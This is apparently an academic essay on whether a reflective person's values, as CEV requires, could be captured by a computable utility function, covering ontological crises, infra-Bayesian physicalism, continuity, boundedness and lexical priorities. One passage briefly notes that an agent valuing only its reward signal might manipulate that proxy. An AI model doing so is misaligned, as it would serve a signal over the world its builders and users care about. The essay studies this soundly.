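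We could require the function to depend only on states, but then it could not take kept promises into account. Or we could require that people be able to understand the function. The commenter objects that an AI extrapolating an octopus's values could produce something pretty alien. Fred's extrapolated values might also fail this test, since Yudkowsky allows that a person's extrapolated volition could be incomprehensible to that person.

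These tests also let in functions that we want to exclude. One example is the function that gives 1 if a certain rock is lying on the beach and 0 if it isn't. This function is simple, depends only on states, and is easy to understand, but the rock maximises it just by lying on the beach.

A more promising approach is to decide in advance which differences between outcomes count. A biologist studying how a bacterium searches for food might count only the energy it gains and spends. The bacterium could then fail the test, for example by wasting energy swimming in circles. But the biologist chose that measure, whereas the natural judge of which differences count for a person's values is that person.

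### Does the charge reach CEV?

CEV avoids much of the difficulty because it doesn't have to infer Fred's values from his behaviour alone. If he stays at home all his life, the trivial function assigns equal utility to any two voyages he might have taken. That misrepresents his preferences if he says, on reflection, that he would have preferred the safer of the two.

Fred can also say which differences matter to him. So can the diner, and if they say the hour never mattered, the function that made their choices consistent by counting the hour misrepresents them.

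But CEV needs the judgements Fred would make once he had finished reflecting, and the AI has to predict them. Unlike a thermostat, Fred reasons, so there are facts about his reasoning that a prediction can get right or wrong. If the procedure ignored those facts, we would learn no more about Fred from its results than from the leaves of Yudkowsky's potted plant.

Another difficulty is that Fred can judge only a few gambles, and the axioms do little to extend his judgements to other histories. If a history has a utility of 0.6, the axioms allow a history that differs only in the position of one grain of sand to have a utility of 0.1. Fred would find this absurd, because he cares about things like friends, boats and villages, and moving the grain affects none of them. Almost everything we could infer about his utility function depends on these concepts, but a complete physical description of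 a history might not contain them.

### Reductive utility

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski, a researcher who works on theories of rational agency, gives the name "reductive utility" to a view with three tenets:

- A rational agent's beliefs are about worlds, which are possible physical configurations of the whole universe.
- A utility function that gives each world a real number represents the agent's preferences.
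- This function is computable, so a program could work out its value for any world to any desired accuracy.

Demski describes the view to argue against it, and admits that he may be attacking a straw man. He later explained that he had combined several separate points for illustration. One can accept the first two tenets without the third, which raises its own problems when a history never ends. A utility function over world-histories, as people usually imagine it for CEV, needs something close to the first two tenets.

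On this view, the universe consists of some basic stuff, such as quarks or vibrating strings. The basic facts about this stuff are logically independent of one another, and together they determine everything else. Demski allows small exceptions, such as facts about where in the universe the agent is.

The second tenet rules out moral facts that cannot be derived from facts about the universe, so once we know everything about a world, we cannot still be uncertain about its utility. If Fred knew every physical fact about fishing and still wondered whether it was wrong, his utility function would already have to contain the answer, and he would only need to work it out.

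It also means the function has to find what Fred values in a description that doesn't mention it. Demski says that if the universe is made of quarks and utility depends on beauty and consciousness, the function needs a beauty-detector and a consciousness-detector.

Suppose Fred values having friends. His utility function would have to identify the human bodies from the positions of all the particles over seventy years, determine what the people were thinking and feeling, and decide which of them were his friends. It would have to exclude someone who flattered him only to get his boat, even if Fred never found out. Fred can recognise most of his friends, but he has never had to do so from a list of particles and couldn't write down a procedure for it.

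### When physics changes

Even a perfect detector might stop working if physicists revised their theory of what the world is made of. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An ontology here is the set of things and states that a model uses to describe the world.

His example is an agent that learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in its basic description. It can no longer use its old goal to judge which states are better.

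An agent could avoid the crisis by valuing only its own sensations or a reward signal, because those stay the same when its theory changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and the signal is only a proxy that the agent might manipulate. It wouldn't satisfy Fred either, since he wants his friends to be happy, not just to look happy to him.

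De Blanc proposes translating the utility function instead. For each state in the new model, his method gives a probability that it corresponds to each state in the old one. Write φ(r | s) for the probability that new state s corresponds to old state r. The utility of s is then the average of the old utilities, weighted by these probabilities:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(r | s) × U_old(r), summed over all old states r.

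To find a good φ, de Blanc also uses a second translation, from the old model to the new one. Suppose the agent is considering a step to the right. It can predict the result in the new model, or it can translate its present state into the old model, predict the result there, and translate that back. The two predictions should match as closely as possible. The same goes for predictions that start in the old model and pass through the new one. The two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also match. De Blanc measures the total mismatch with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and a program adjusts both translations to reduce it.

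He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. The table gives the best translation from ten runs of the program. The last column shows the result of the same translation if the old locations had utilities of 0, 4, 8 and 10.

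| New location | Corresponding old location | Utility for de Blanc's agent | Utility if the old values were 0, 4, 8, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 10 |

The agent should still go to the right end, which is the intuitive answer. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, and the calculation becomes impractical for large models.

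The method also can't distinguish states that predict the same things but differ in value, because it matches states by what they predict. Suppose Fred's old model includes a state in which fish feel pain and one in which they don't, and both lead to the same movements and sensations. Swapping these states in the translation wouldn't change the mismatch. The method therefore gives no reason to prefer the translation that correctly identifies which state includes pain, even though that difference might be what Fred cares about most.

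De Blanc ends by observing that people go through ontological crises too, and that we should find out how they resolve them.

### Rescuing what people value

Yudkowsky answers with an example in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, in which humans value warmth for its own sake and want the world to be warm, not just to feel warm. Scientists then prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Someone might despair and conclude that the universe contains no real warmth, only moving particles. Yudkowsky thinks this person should instead reason that valuable things can have parts, that warmth turned out to be made of moving particles, and that the water in the kettle is as warm as it ever was.

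He proposes a default rule that when something you value, X, turns out to consist of Y, you should feel about Y as you felt about X unless other considerations change your mind. The same rule would apply to someone who learns that happiness consists of neurons firing.

The rule is harder to apply when X turns out to be more than one thing. Yudkowsky imagines people who value the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as a single kind of warmth. If they learned that the two are physically different, they might decide that there are two valuable kinds of warmth or come to feel differently about one of them, and the physical facts would not determine which.

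Consistency does not settle the simpler case either. Yudkowsky compares someone who still values warmth, now understood as moving particles, with someone who has stopped valuing it. Neither has any inner conflict left, so a confused person who only wanted to be consistent could become either. He argues for keeping the value by appealing to the intuitions people have before they adopt a theory. He thinks it would not be very sensible to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere. One way to find a natural resolution is to ask what you would value if you had always known the truth and nobody had suggested you should be upset about it.

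If Yudkowsky is right about this, Fred's reflection could end in a utility function that values warmth or in one that doesn't, and both would satisfy the axioms. The CEV hypothesis therefore holds only if Fred's intuitions reliably lead him in one direction. That seems likely for warmth and happiness but is less clear for free will, where Yudkowsky acknowledges that people may struggle to reconcile their sense of freedom with deterministic laws. He also applies the rule to the idea of a utility function itself. People's actual preferences are inconsistent, so he thinks we should try to recover reasonably coherent preferences from them rather than conclude that nobody wants anything.

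CEV has one advantage over de Blanc's agent, because a Fred who "knew more" would learn the new physics and could decide for himself what to value in it. But the AI may not know which physical theory is true. It would then need Fred's utilities for the histories that each candidate theory allows, all on one scale, to compare a gamble over histories of fields with a gamble over histories of strings.

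### Valuing computations

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the problem of changing ontologies can be solved without giving up utility functions. In a review of Demski's post, she agreed that the problem is real, but she thought his solution, which is to value propositions instead of worlds, offered only a hint of an answer. She pointed instead to a theory she had developed with Alexander Appel.

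Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, propose assigning value to the computations that physical processes carry out, not to the processes themselves. A theory of particles and a theory of fields describe different physical states, but both can imply that the universe runs a certain program. If Fred's utility function depends only on which programs run and what results they give, it doesn't need to be translated when the theory of physics changes.

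The theory therefore needs a test of whether a physical history has run a given computation. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) explains the test using 7 × 9. We start with every conceivable set of answers to the computations we are interested in, most of them wrong, and remove the sets that are incompatible with what happens in the physical history. If all the remaining sets give the same answer to 7 × 9, the universe has run that computation. For example, someone may have entered it into a working calculator or arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid. If the remaining sets give different answers, such as 16 and 42, nothing in the history depended on the answer, so the computation didn't run.

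Kosoy and Appel considered giving each physical theory its own map to the things an agent values, but they argue that this makes some bizarre hypotheses too easy to state. Once a hypothesis includes a way to identify paperclips, adding that a constant of nature will double if all the paperclips are red makes it only slightly more complex. An agent that favours simple hypotheses would give this one far too much weight. De Blanc's method may be less vulnerable, because it calculates the map from the structure of the two models.

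Infra-Bayesianism keeps the utility function but changes how an agent ranks gambles. The agent can have a set of probability distributions, and it judges each plan by the lowest expected utility that any of them gives. If it knows only that a coin's chance of landing heads is between 40 and 60 per cent, it values a bet that pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails at 4. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't support this rule, so Fred would need some other reason to accept it.

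The theory still needs detectors, because someone has to specify which programs count as a happy friend or a fish in pain. It also requires everything Fred values to be computational, but he might decide on reflection that a perfect simulation of his wife is not his wife.

Kosoy admits a caveat called the monotonicity principle. The original theory can establish that a computation runs, but never that it doesn't, since a closer look at the world might always reveal it. As a result, the utility function can never decrease when more computations run. For a selfish agent, death must be the worst possible outcome, and extra copies of itself must always be an improvement. For an unselfish agent, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything that matters.

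Many people would reject this after any amount of reflection. If Fred thinks that thirty years of torture would be worse than dying at once, no utility function allowed by the original theory can represent his view. Kosoy and Appel recognise that people seem to have such preferences. They think the most plausible explanation is that humans are not perfect physicalists, so the theory may not describe them as it stands. They also consider that the formalism may be wrong. Another possibility they raise is that nobody can be certain what follows death, so people who rank death above torture may have different beliefs about what comes after it. They list accepting the principle's odd consequences as the least plausible option.

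The 2025 post removes the principle by changing the rule that infers computations from physics. The new rule starts from only those possibilities under the old rule in which the fewest computations run, so it no longer has to allow that every computation might be running. A utility function can then rank torture below death. But Kosoy and Appel had already considered a simpler change of this kind, and warned that it would break the link between rough and detailed descriptions of the same world. In their theory, replacing a description in terms of ordinary objects with one in terms of atoms can only add to what the agent knows about which computations run. If their warning also applies to the new rule, the theory can allow for fates worse than death only by losing some of its ability to accommodate better physics.

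## What computing a utility from an endless history requires

Before a program can value a history, the history has to be written in symbols. The simplest notation is an endless string of bits. We put the basic facts about the world in a fixed order, then write 1 for each fact that holds and 0 for each that doesn't. If the world has a first day but no last one, the facts about day 1 can come first, then those about day 2, and so on. If the only fact about each day is whether Fred goes fishing, the string 0110… describes a world in which he fishes on days 2 and 3 but not on days 1 and 4.

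*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* defines computability for functions on such strings. A utility function U is computable if there is a program that, given any history h and any error margin ε greater than zero, prints a fraction within ε of U(h) and then halts. The definition requires only an approximation because most real numbers have endless decimal expansions. The same program has to work for every history, so a program that always prints −10 does not compute U if some histories have a different utility.

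An endless history doesn't fit in a computer's memory, so we imagine it on a tape that the program reads as it goes. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) points out that the program can have read only a finite initial segment at any stage. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) uses an older, equivalent definition with two programs that read finite initial segments of a history. One computes a lower bound on the utility and the other an upper bound, and the bounds converge to the true value as the segment gets longer.

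### Why a computable function must be continuous

Suppose a program computes U. We give it a history h and a margin ε, and it halts after a million steps. It reads at most one bit per step, so it has read at most a million bits of h. Let n be the position of the furthest bit it read.

On any other history h′ that agrees with h on the first n bits, the program reads the same bits, takes the same steps and prints the same fraction q. Since q is within ε of both U(h) and U(h′), they differ by at most 2ε.

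Since ε can be as small as we like, for every history and every degree of precision, some finite beginning of the history determines its utility to that precision. This means U must be continuous, giving close values to close histories, where two histories are close if they agree for a long time from the start.

The value of n may depend on the history, but for any fixed ε there is a limit on n that holds for all histories. To see why, call a finite string unfinished if the program reads all of it and then goes on to read another bit. Suppose there were unfinished strings of every length. Infinitely many of them would share a first bit, so we pick that bit. Infinitely many of those would share a second bit, so we pick that one, and so on. This gives an endless history whose every beginning is unfinished. The program would never halt on that history, which contradicts our assumption that it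 halts on all of them.

So there must be a length N at which no string is unfinished, and the program never reads more than N bits of any history. This argument is a case of König's lemma and relies on a property called compactness.

U is therefore bounded. There are only 2ᴺ strings of length N, so the program can print at most 2ᴺ different numbers, and every utility lies within ε of one of them.

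A program can also find N. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) describe a procedure for this in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*. It runs the utility program on each string of length 1, and moves on to longer strings whenever the utility program tries to read a bit past the end of a string. König's lemma guarantees that the procedure will stop. They use this result to show that an AI in a world with finitely many states can learn a nearly optimal plan for any computable objective from finitely many trials. The AI treats the endless task as one that ends after N steps and accepts a small error.

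A finite computation can deal with infinitely many endless histories at once. Mathematics and Computation's *Seemingly impossible functional programs* (2007) presents a program by Ulrich Berger that does something similar with endless bit strings. Given any yes-or-no test that halts on every such string, the program determines in finite time whether all of them pass.

The proof requires each symbol to have only finitely many possible values. Sequences of arbitrary whole numbers do not form a compact space, as Ziegler notes in lecture slides. If a history could begin with any whole number, a utility function equal to that number would be computable but unbounded. De Blanc considers an agent that gives some probability to every computable way the world could respond to it, where those probabilities don't shrink too erratically. If the agent's utility function is computable and unbounded, the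 expected utility of every plan is infinite or undefined, because some possible worlds have utilities that grow faster than their probabilities shrink. This problem doesn't arise if histories are endless strings of bits and every such string is a possible history, because every computable utility function is then bounded.

### A function that a week can settle

Suppose Fred gets a reward r of 1 on each day that he catches a fish and 0 on every other day, and the reward on day t counts for 2⁻ᵗ. His utility is then

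U = r₁/2 + r₂/4 + r₃/8 + …

After n days, the remaining rewards can add at most 2⁻ⁿ. After seven days this is 1/128, or about 0.008, so any two histories that agree for the first week have utilities within 0.01 of each other. Six days would not guarantee this, because the remaining rewards could add up to 1/64, or about 0.016. If Fred catches a fish only on days 1, 3 and 4 of the first week, his utility is between 0.6875 and 0.6954, whatever happens afterwards.

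The weights can shrink much more slowly. If the first day has a weight of 1 and each later day's weight is 1 per cent less than the one before, the program has to read 917 days, about two and a half years, to calculate the total to within 0.01.

Rewards can also depend on what happened earlier. Yang and colleagues prove that the discounted total from a "reward machine" is computable. A reward machine has finitely many internal states, changes state in response to events, and gives a reward for each change. Such a machine could keep track of Fred's promise to give away his boat. It would enter one state if he promised the boat to Ann and another if he promised it to Bea, and it would give a reward of 1 only if he then gave the boat to the person he had promised it to. A utility function can therefore depend on the past and still be computable, as long as sufficiently late events make little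 difference to it.

A continuous utility function may still be uncomputable. Number all possible programs, and suppose that fishing on day t adds 2⁻ᵗ to Fred's utility if program number t eventually halts, and nothing if it runs forever. A long enough beginning of the history still fixes the total as closely as we like. But a program that computed this utility function could determine whether program 50 halts by evaluating the history in which Fred fishes only on day 50, and it could do the same for every other program. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve this problem, known as the halting problem, for every program, so no program can compute this utility function.

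### The button

Demski's example in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* involves a simpler preference. Fred has a button he may push on any day. He gets 10 if he ever pushes it and −10 if he never does. The string 0001… means he first pushes it on the fourth day.

A program could search the string for a 1 and print 10 if it finds one. But if Fred never pushes the button, the string is 0000… and the search never ends.

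No program can compute this function. Suppose one could, and we run it on the all-zero history with a margin of error of 1. It must print a number between −11 and −9 and halt after reading finitely many zeros, say a billion. If we then run it on the history in which Fred waits a billion days and pushes the button on the next, it reads the same billion zeros and prints the same number, but the correct answer is now 10. The same argument works for any margin below 10.

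De Blanc's two bounds show the same thing, because after any number of zeros the best lower bound is still −10 and the best upper bound is still 10. The bounds meet as soon as a 1 appears, but they never move in the all-zero history.

A program can still approximate the utility from below. It starts with an estimate of −10 and changes it to 10 if it finds a push. The estimate never decreases, and for every history it is eventually correct. Wyeth and Hutter call a function lower semicomputable if a program can approximate it in this way. But the program cannot halt on the all-zero history and guarantee that its estimate is final.

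Wyeth and Hutter have another reason for requiring continuity. Without it, there may be no best plan. In their example, an agent gets a reward of 1 − 1/t if it first takes a certain action at time t, and nothing if it never does. If the action is pushing the button, Fred gets 0.5 for pushing it on day 2, 0.9 on day 10 and 0.99 on day 100. He should push it at some point, but whichever day he picks, he would do better to wait one more day. They prove that a best plan always exists if the utility function is continuous.

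Some discontinuities don't affect what an agent should do. Yang and colleagues describe an objective that gives 0 to a single endless path, abaabaaab…, in which each run of a's is one longer than the last, and 1 to every other path. No program can compute this objective, because no finite beginning shows that a path will follow the pattern forever. But if the world and the agent's memory together have only finitely many states, the chance of producing that path is zero, so the agent loses nothing by ignoring it.

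The button matters more, since Fred might really never push it. One could replace his preference with a similar one that is computable. Yang and colleagues analyse a logic in which the word "eventually" has a random expiry date. Suppose Fred's opportunity has a 1 per cent chance of expiring each day, and each history's utility is its expected result. Pushing the button on day n is then worth −10 + 20 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹, which is 10 on the first day and about 0 on day 70. After 757 days without a push, the utility is within 0.01 of −10 whatever Fred does next. But Fred originally didn't mind waiting, and now the first day's delay lowers the utility by 0.2. This doesn't settle whether a reflective person could reasonably insist on the original preference.

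### Worlds given as programs

So far, the utility program has had to read the history bit by bit. If a world's laws are computable, we could instead give it the text of a program that generates the whole history. That text is finite, and sometimes it makes the answer obvious. For example, if the text amounts to "print 0 for every day", Fred never pushes the button.

A world-program takes the number of a day as input and outputs 0 or 1, or runs forever without giving an output. Many programs with different code give the same outputs and so describe the same history. The utility should therefore depend only on the outputs, not on the code.

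If we also require a utility for every program, including those that fail to answer, the only computable utility functions are constant. The proof uses the Rice–Shapiro theorem, which applies when some procedure halts on exactly those programs whose answers have a certain property. A set of answers then has the property if and only if some finite part of it does, where a finite part gives answers for only finitely many days.

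Let c be the utility of a program that never answers anything, and let a be any number below c. We can confirm that a program has a utability above a by computing its utility more and more precisely until the result is clearly above a. The silent program has this property. Its set of answers is empty, and the empty set is a finite part of every set of answers, so every program has the property too. Since this holds for every a below c, no program has a utility below c. The same argument with "below b", for every b above c, shows that no program has a utility above c. Every program therefore has utility c.

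For example, suppose a utility function gave −10 to the silent program and 10 to a program describing a happy life for Fred. For any program M, we can write a new program that first runs M in silence and then, if M halts, describes the happy life. The new program is worth 10 if M halts and −10 if it doesn't, so a program that could compute this utility function could solve the halting problem.

We could admit only programs that answer for every day, on the grounds that a program that never answers doesn't describe a world. The utility then need not be constant. For example, we can value Fred's fishing by running the world-program for the first seven days. But no program can tell in general which programs are admissible, so someone has to guarantee that each one we receive is. Wyeth and Hutter face a similar difficulty with an idealised learning agent, because no algorithm can pick out the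 hypotheses that will never stop making predictions.

Even with this guarantee, a computable utility function must be continuous at every history that an admissible program can generate. This follows from a theorem that Georg Kreisel, Daniel Lacombe and Joseph Shoenfield proved in the 1950s, and that Grigori Ceitin proved independently. Hoyrup and Rojas (2014) explain in *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute* that a machine deciding whether a program's endless output has some property can do no better by reading the program's text than by running it.

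The button example shows this directly. For any program M, we can write a world-program in which Fred pushes the button on day n if M halts after exactly n steps. The world-program can compute what happens on any day n by running M for n steps. Fred eventually pushes the button if and only if M halts, so computing his utility to within 1 would again solve the halting problem. Some world-programs are easy to judge, such as "print 0 for every day", but no method works for all of them.

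The program's text does contain some additional information, but Hoyrup and Rojas show that, for a wide range of tasks, it helps only by giving an upper limit on the length of the shortest program with the same output. Suppose we know that a program of at most 1,000 characters generates Fred's world. Only finitely many histories are then possible, and a long enough run of zeros would rule out all of them except the one in which he never pushes the button. But no program can calculate, for every such limit, how long the run must be, since that would also solve the halting problem.

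The extra information can help with one-sided tests, where a program has to halt only if the answer is yes. Richard Friedberg found an example in 1958, which we can adapt to the button. We can number all the programs and call a history predictable if Fred never pushes the button, or if he first pushes it on some day n and a program numbered below n/2 outputs 0 for every day before n and 1 for day n. Someone who knows that Fred's world-program is number p can watch the first 2p days. If he hasn't pushed the button by then, his history must be predictable, because any first push would come on a day n greater than 2p, and program p would then be a match numbered below n/2. If he has pushed it, they can search the programs numbered below n/2 for one that matches.

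Someone who sees only the history could never confirm that the all-zero history is predictable. Programs numbered below n/2 can account for fewer than half of the first n days, so an unpredictable push is still possible after any run of zeros. This one-sided test is not enough to compute a utility function, because a utility function has to give the right number in every case.

If we restrict the worlds to those that programs can generate, U also no longer has to be bounded. Our proof by König's lemma relies on an endless history that might be one no program generates. The all-zero history doesn't have this problem, since a program can generate it. *König's Lemma and the Kleene Tree* (Bauer, 2006) explains how to construct an unbounded example from the Kleene tree, a set of finite bit strings that includes strings of every length. A program can check whether a string is in the tree, but every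 history that a program can generate eventually leaves it. If a history's utility is the number of the day on which it leaves, we can compute the utility of every such history by waiting, and the utilities have no upper limit because the tree contains strings of every length.

### Does the result depend on the notation?

One can object that the button causes trouble only because we chose a bad way to write histories. If Fred cares only about whether he ever pushes it, a single symbol could stand for the whole history. To keep the daily record, we could put an extra bit in front of it that is 1 if he ever pushes the button and 0 if he never does. A program could then compute his utility by reading the first bit.

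The objection is mathematically correct, because a function is computable only relative to some notation. But to write the extra bit, someone would already have to know whether Fred will ever push the button. If a program could work that out from the daily record, we could use it to compute the utility from the record, which no program can do.

If programs can translate between two notations in both directions, the same utility functions are computable in both. Hoyrup and Rojas make the corresponding point about ways of numbering programs. Reordering each day's facts therefore doesn't change which utility functions are computable, but adding a bit that summarises the whole future does.

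One reason to prefer the daily record is that it resembles what anyone in the world could observe. Fred can notice that he hasn't pushed the button today, but he can't notice that he will never push it.

The extra bit also allows computable utilities to be unbounded again. If the first bit is 1, a program can search for the day Fred first pushes the button and be sure of finding it, however late it comes. A utility equal to the number of that day, or to 0 if he never pushes it, is therefore computable but has no upper limit. The proof of boundedness fails because not every string is now a possible history. A 1 followed only by zeros is impossible, since the 1 means that Fred pushes the button on some day.

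Richer preferences would need more such bits. Fred might also want to catch fish, though never enough to outweigh the button, and he might care whether his village survives forever or whether a feud ever ends. The notation's designer would have to know which of these things matter to him. At the extreme, the designer could write each history's utility in front of it, and a program would only have to copy the number. Every utility function is therefore computable in some such notation. But this wouldn't help an AI work out Fred's values, because somebody would already have had to value every history.

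### Worlds that end

If Fred's world lasts only 10,000 days, the button is no longer a problem, because a program can read all 10,000 bits and print 10 or −10. A commenter on the forum post *Does the Utility Function Halt?* makes the general point that if the universe has only finitely many possible states, a program can look up the utility of each one in a table.

The commenter later noticed an exception. The probabilities we use to measure someone's utilities might be uncomputable numbers. If Fred were indifferent between staying at home and a voyage whose chance of success was such a number, no program could compute the utility of staying at home to arbitrary precision. But for any given margin of error, we could round the numbers and a finite table would be enough.

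If there are infinitely many worlds, a utility function over them can be uncomputable even when each world has a finite description. The same commenter imagines numbering an infinite list of universes and assigning a utility of $1 to each universe whose number encodes a program that halts, and $0 to the rest. Every universe has a finite label, but computing the utilities would require solving the halting problem.

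With finitely many worlds, the obstacle is the size of the table. If thirty yes-or-no facts about Fred's island can change each day, a history of ten days contains 300 facts. There are 2³⁰⁰ such histories, so the table needs about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries. The observable universe is usually estimated to contain 10⁸⁰ atoms, so the table would need about twenty billion entries for every atom.

Continuous functions on endless histories can require tables just as large. Computing Fred's fishing rewards to within 0.01 takes seven bits, so the table has only 128 entries. But if each day contained 300 yes-or-no facts that mattered, the table for the first day alone would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries.

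A program doesn't need a table if the function follows a short rule. For example, if each of the 300 facts adds a fixed amount to Fred's utility, the program needs to store only 300 numbers. But few of the possible functions follow a short rule. There are 2 to the power 2³⁰⁰ ways just to sort the histories into good and bad, and fewer than 2ⁿ programs are shorter than n bits. Nearly all of these functions therefore need a program about as long as a table with one bit for every history. Fred's utility function could fit in a computer only if it were one of the exceptions.

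## Whether a reflective person could have values that no computable function captures

A utility function that needs a table too large to build is still computable in principle. But there are values that no program could calculate, and some that no utility function could represent. These values matter for CEV only if a person could still hold them after reflecting on them.

### Ever and never

Suppose Fred concludes, after long reflection, that he wants humanity never to die out. He assigns utility 1 to every history in which it survives forever and 0 to all others. This preference is discontinuous, like the one about the button, because no finite beginning of a history can guarantee that humanity survives forever.

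A program can still start with an estimate of 1 and change it to 0 if humanity dies out. Mathematicians call a function limit computable if a program's successive estimates approach the right value for every history, even if nobody can tell when the estimates are close. Fred's survival function and his function for the button are both limit computable.

Other values can't be captured even by a program that revises its guesses forever. Suppose Fred wants people to live on his island in infinitely many years, however often storms drive them away. Take any program that reads a history year by year and guesses whether it satisfies him, and suppose the island starts out empty. If the program is to succeed, its guesses must eventually fall close to 0, since the island might stay empty. Once they do, we let people return and stay until the guesses rise close to 1, then empty the island again, and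 keep repeating this. The resulting history satisfies Fred, because people live on the island in infinitely many years, but the program's guesses never settle near 1.

Someone who thinks extinction would be just as bad whenever it came cannot accept a continuous utility function, because every continuous function on strings of bits has some date after which nothing can make more than a tiny difference. If Fred settled for one that counted each year of survival for 1 per cent less than the one before, everything after the first thousand years would make up about 0.004 per cent of the total. He would hardly care whether humanity died out in the year 1001 or never. Slower discounting would make the date later but would not remove it.

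### Values with no upper limit

Fred might also think that every additional happy life adds the same amount of value, so enough lives could raise the utility above any number. If every string of bits is a possible history, no program can compute such a function, because computable functions on those strings are bounded. A notation that gave the number of lives directly would avoid this problem, but Fred might still be unable to calculate expected utilities.

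The simplest proof comes from de Blanc (2018), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*. An agent enters a whole number into an unknown environment, which returns another whole number. De Blanc makes these assumptions:

- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function from whole numbers to whole numbers that fits its finitely many observations so far.
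- Each of these hypotheses has a positive probability. The probabilities need not be computable, but a program can calculate a positive lower limit for each one from the hypothesis's position in a list of all programs.
- The utility of the outputs is unbounded, and its size is always at least that of some unbounded computable function.

It follows that the expected utility of any input the agent hasn't yet tried is undefined.

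To prove this, let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs on the list returns for the new input, ignoring programs that never halt. No computable function F can be greater than B for every n. If F were, a program could find its own number p on the list and return F(p), which would make B(p) at least F(p). In fact, B(n) exceeds any given computable function for infinitely many n.

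We can turn each program that returns an answer into a hypothesis that fits all the observations so far. For the new input, this hypothesis returns an outcome whose utility is at least as large in absolute value as the program's answer. The probabilities of these hypotheses cannot shrink faster than some computable rate, but the utilities outgrow every computable rate infinitely often. Expected utility is the sum of each hypothesis's probability times its utility. Infinitely many terms in this sum have an absolute value of at least 1, so the sum does not converge.

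A short program can specify a number as large as 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰, which takes only a few symbols to write, and the lower limit on a hypothesis's probability might only halve with each extra bit of its program.

When de Blanc extended the result to agents that act repeatedly, he also assumed that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. He calls this perhaps his most philosophically questionable assumption, because it is like caring about your perception of your family rather than about your family. Dropping the assumption is one possible way to avoid the result, and considering fewer hypotheses is another. The simplest way is to use a bounded utility function.

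De Blanc also gives an uncomputable function that avoids the problem. It scores a sequence of perceptions by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates it. This utility is unbounded, but its expected value is finite, roughly because sequences that need long programs have low probabilities. It is hard to imagine a person with this utility function, but it shows that an uncomputable function can have a finite expected value when a computable one does not.

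If Fred's utility function is unbounded, even a gamble on ordinary coin tosses can have infinite expected utility. In the St Petersburg gamble, someone tosses a coin until it lands tails, and Fred gets a history with utility 2ⁿ if this happens on toss n. The probability of that is 2⁻ⁿ, so each possible n adds 1 to the expected utility, and the sum is infinite. If Fred wants to give every such gamble a finite expected utility, his utility function must be bounded.

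But bounded functions also have odd consequences. Suppose n happy lives have a utility of n/(n + 10 billion), which never reaches 1. Ten trillion lives are then worth slightly more than 0.999, so Fred would refuse a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing everyone, however many lives he could add. If he valued every life equally, he would accept a 99.9 per cent risk of losing everyone for a 0.1 per cent chance of more than a thousand times as many lives. A reflective person might dislike both conclusions. De Blanc's theorem is a reason to prefer the bounded function only if Fred insists on ranking all his options by expected utility and takes every computable hypothesis seriously.

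### Absolute priorities

A person has a lexical priority if one value always comes first, as the first letter does in alphabetical order. Suppose Fred would not break a promise for any number of fish. He prefers keeping it and catching ten fish to keeping it and catching none, and he prefers either to breaking it and catching ten.

This violates the continuity axiom, because no gamble between the best and worst of these histories is as good to Fred as the middle one. If the best history has a utility of 1 and the worst has 0, the middle one's utility must be greater than every number below 1, so it must be at least 1. But Fred prefers the best history, so the middle one's utility must also be less than 1, and no real number satisfies both conditions.

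Only the gambles cause a problem here. We could represent Fred's ranking of the histories by assigning 1 − 2⁻ⁿ to n fish and adding 1 if he keeps the promise. Other lexical priorities have no numerical representation even without gambles. Suppose Fred cares first about the exact length of his life, which can be any positive real number, and then about whether he marries. For each length, marrying must have a higher utility than staying single, so there is a gap between the two utilities. Gaps for different lengths cannot overlap, since Fred always prefers a longer life. Each gap contains a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as possible lengths. Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers than fractions, so no utility function can represent this ranking.

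We could instead give Fred two utility functions, one for the promise and one for the fish, and consult the second only when two options tie on the first. But real options almost never give exactly the same chance of keeping a promise, so the fish would hardly ever matter. A program following this rule would also have to recognise exact ties between real numbers, which no program can do in general.

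A large finite weight is usually a good substitute for an infinite one. If Fred can catch at most 10,000 fish and values keeping the promise as much as 10 billion fish, he will put the promise first whenever his options differ by more than one in a million in the chance of keeping it.

People may be more willing to give up absolute priorities than the other values discussed here. If Fred took his priority literally, he could not go fishing for pleasure until he had kept his promise, because he might drown first. He would probably conclude that the promise is very important but not infinitely more important than everything else.

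### Impartiality between endless generations

Suppose Fred cares equally about every generation that will ever live. The mathematician Frank Ramsey thought that favouring earlier generations arose merely from "the weakness of the imagination". We can describe a history by an endless list of numbers, one for each generation's welfare. Economists usually express this impartiality as anonymity, the principle that swapping the welfare of finitely many generations makes a history neither better nor worse. They combine it with the Pareto principle, that one history is better than another if at least one generation is better off and none is worse off.

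No continuous function can satisfy both principles. In some histories, infinitely many generations flourish and infinitely many suffer. By swapping finitely many generations, we can give such a history any finite beginning without changing its utility. But a long enough beginning nearly fixes the value of a continuous function, so every history would need the same utility, which violates the Pareto principle.

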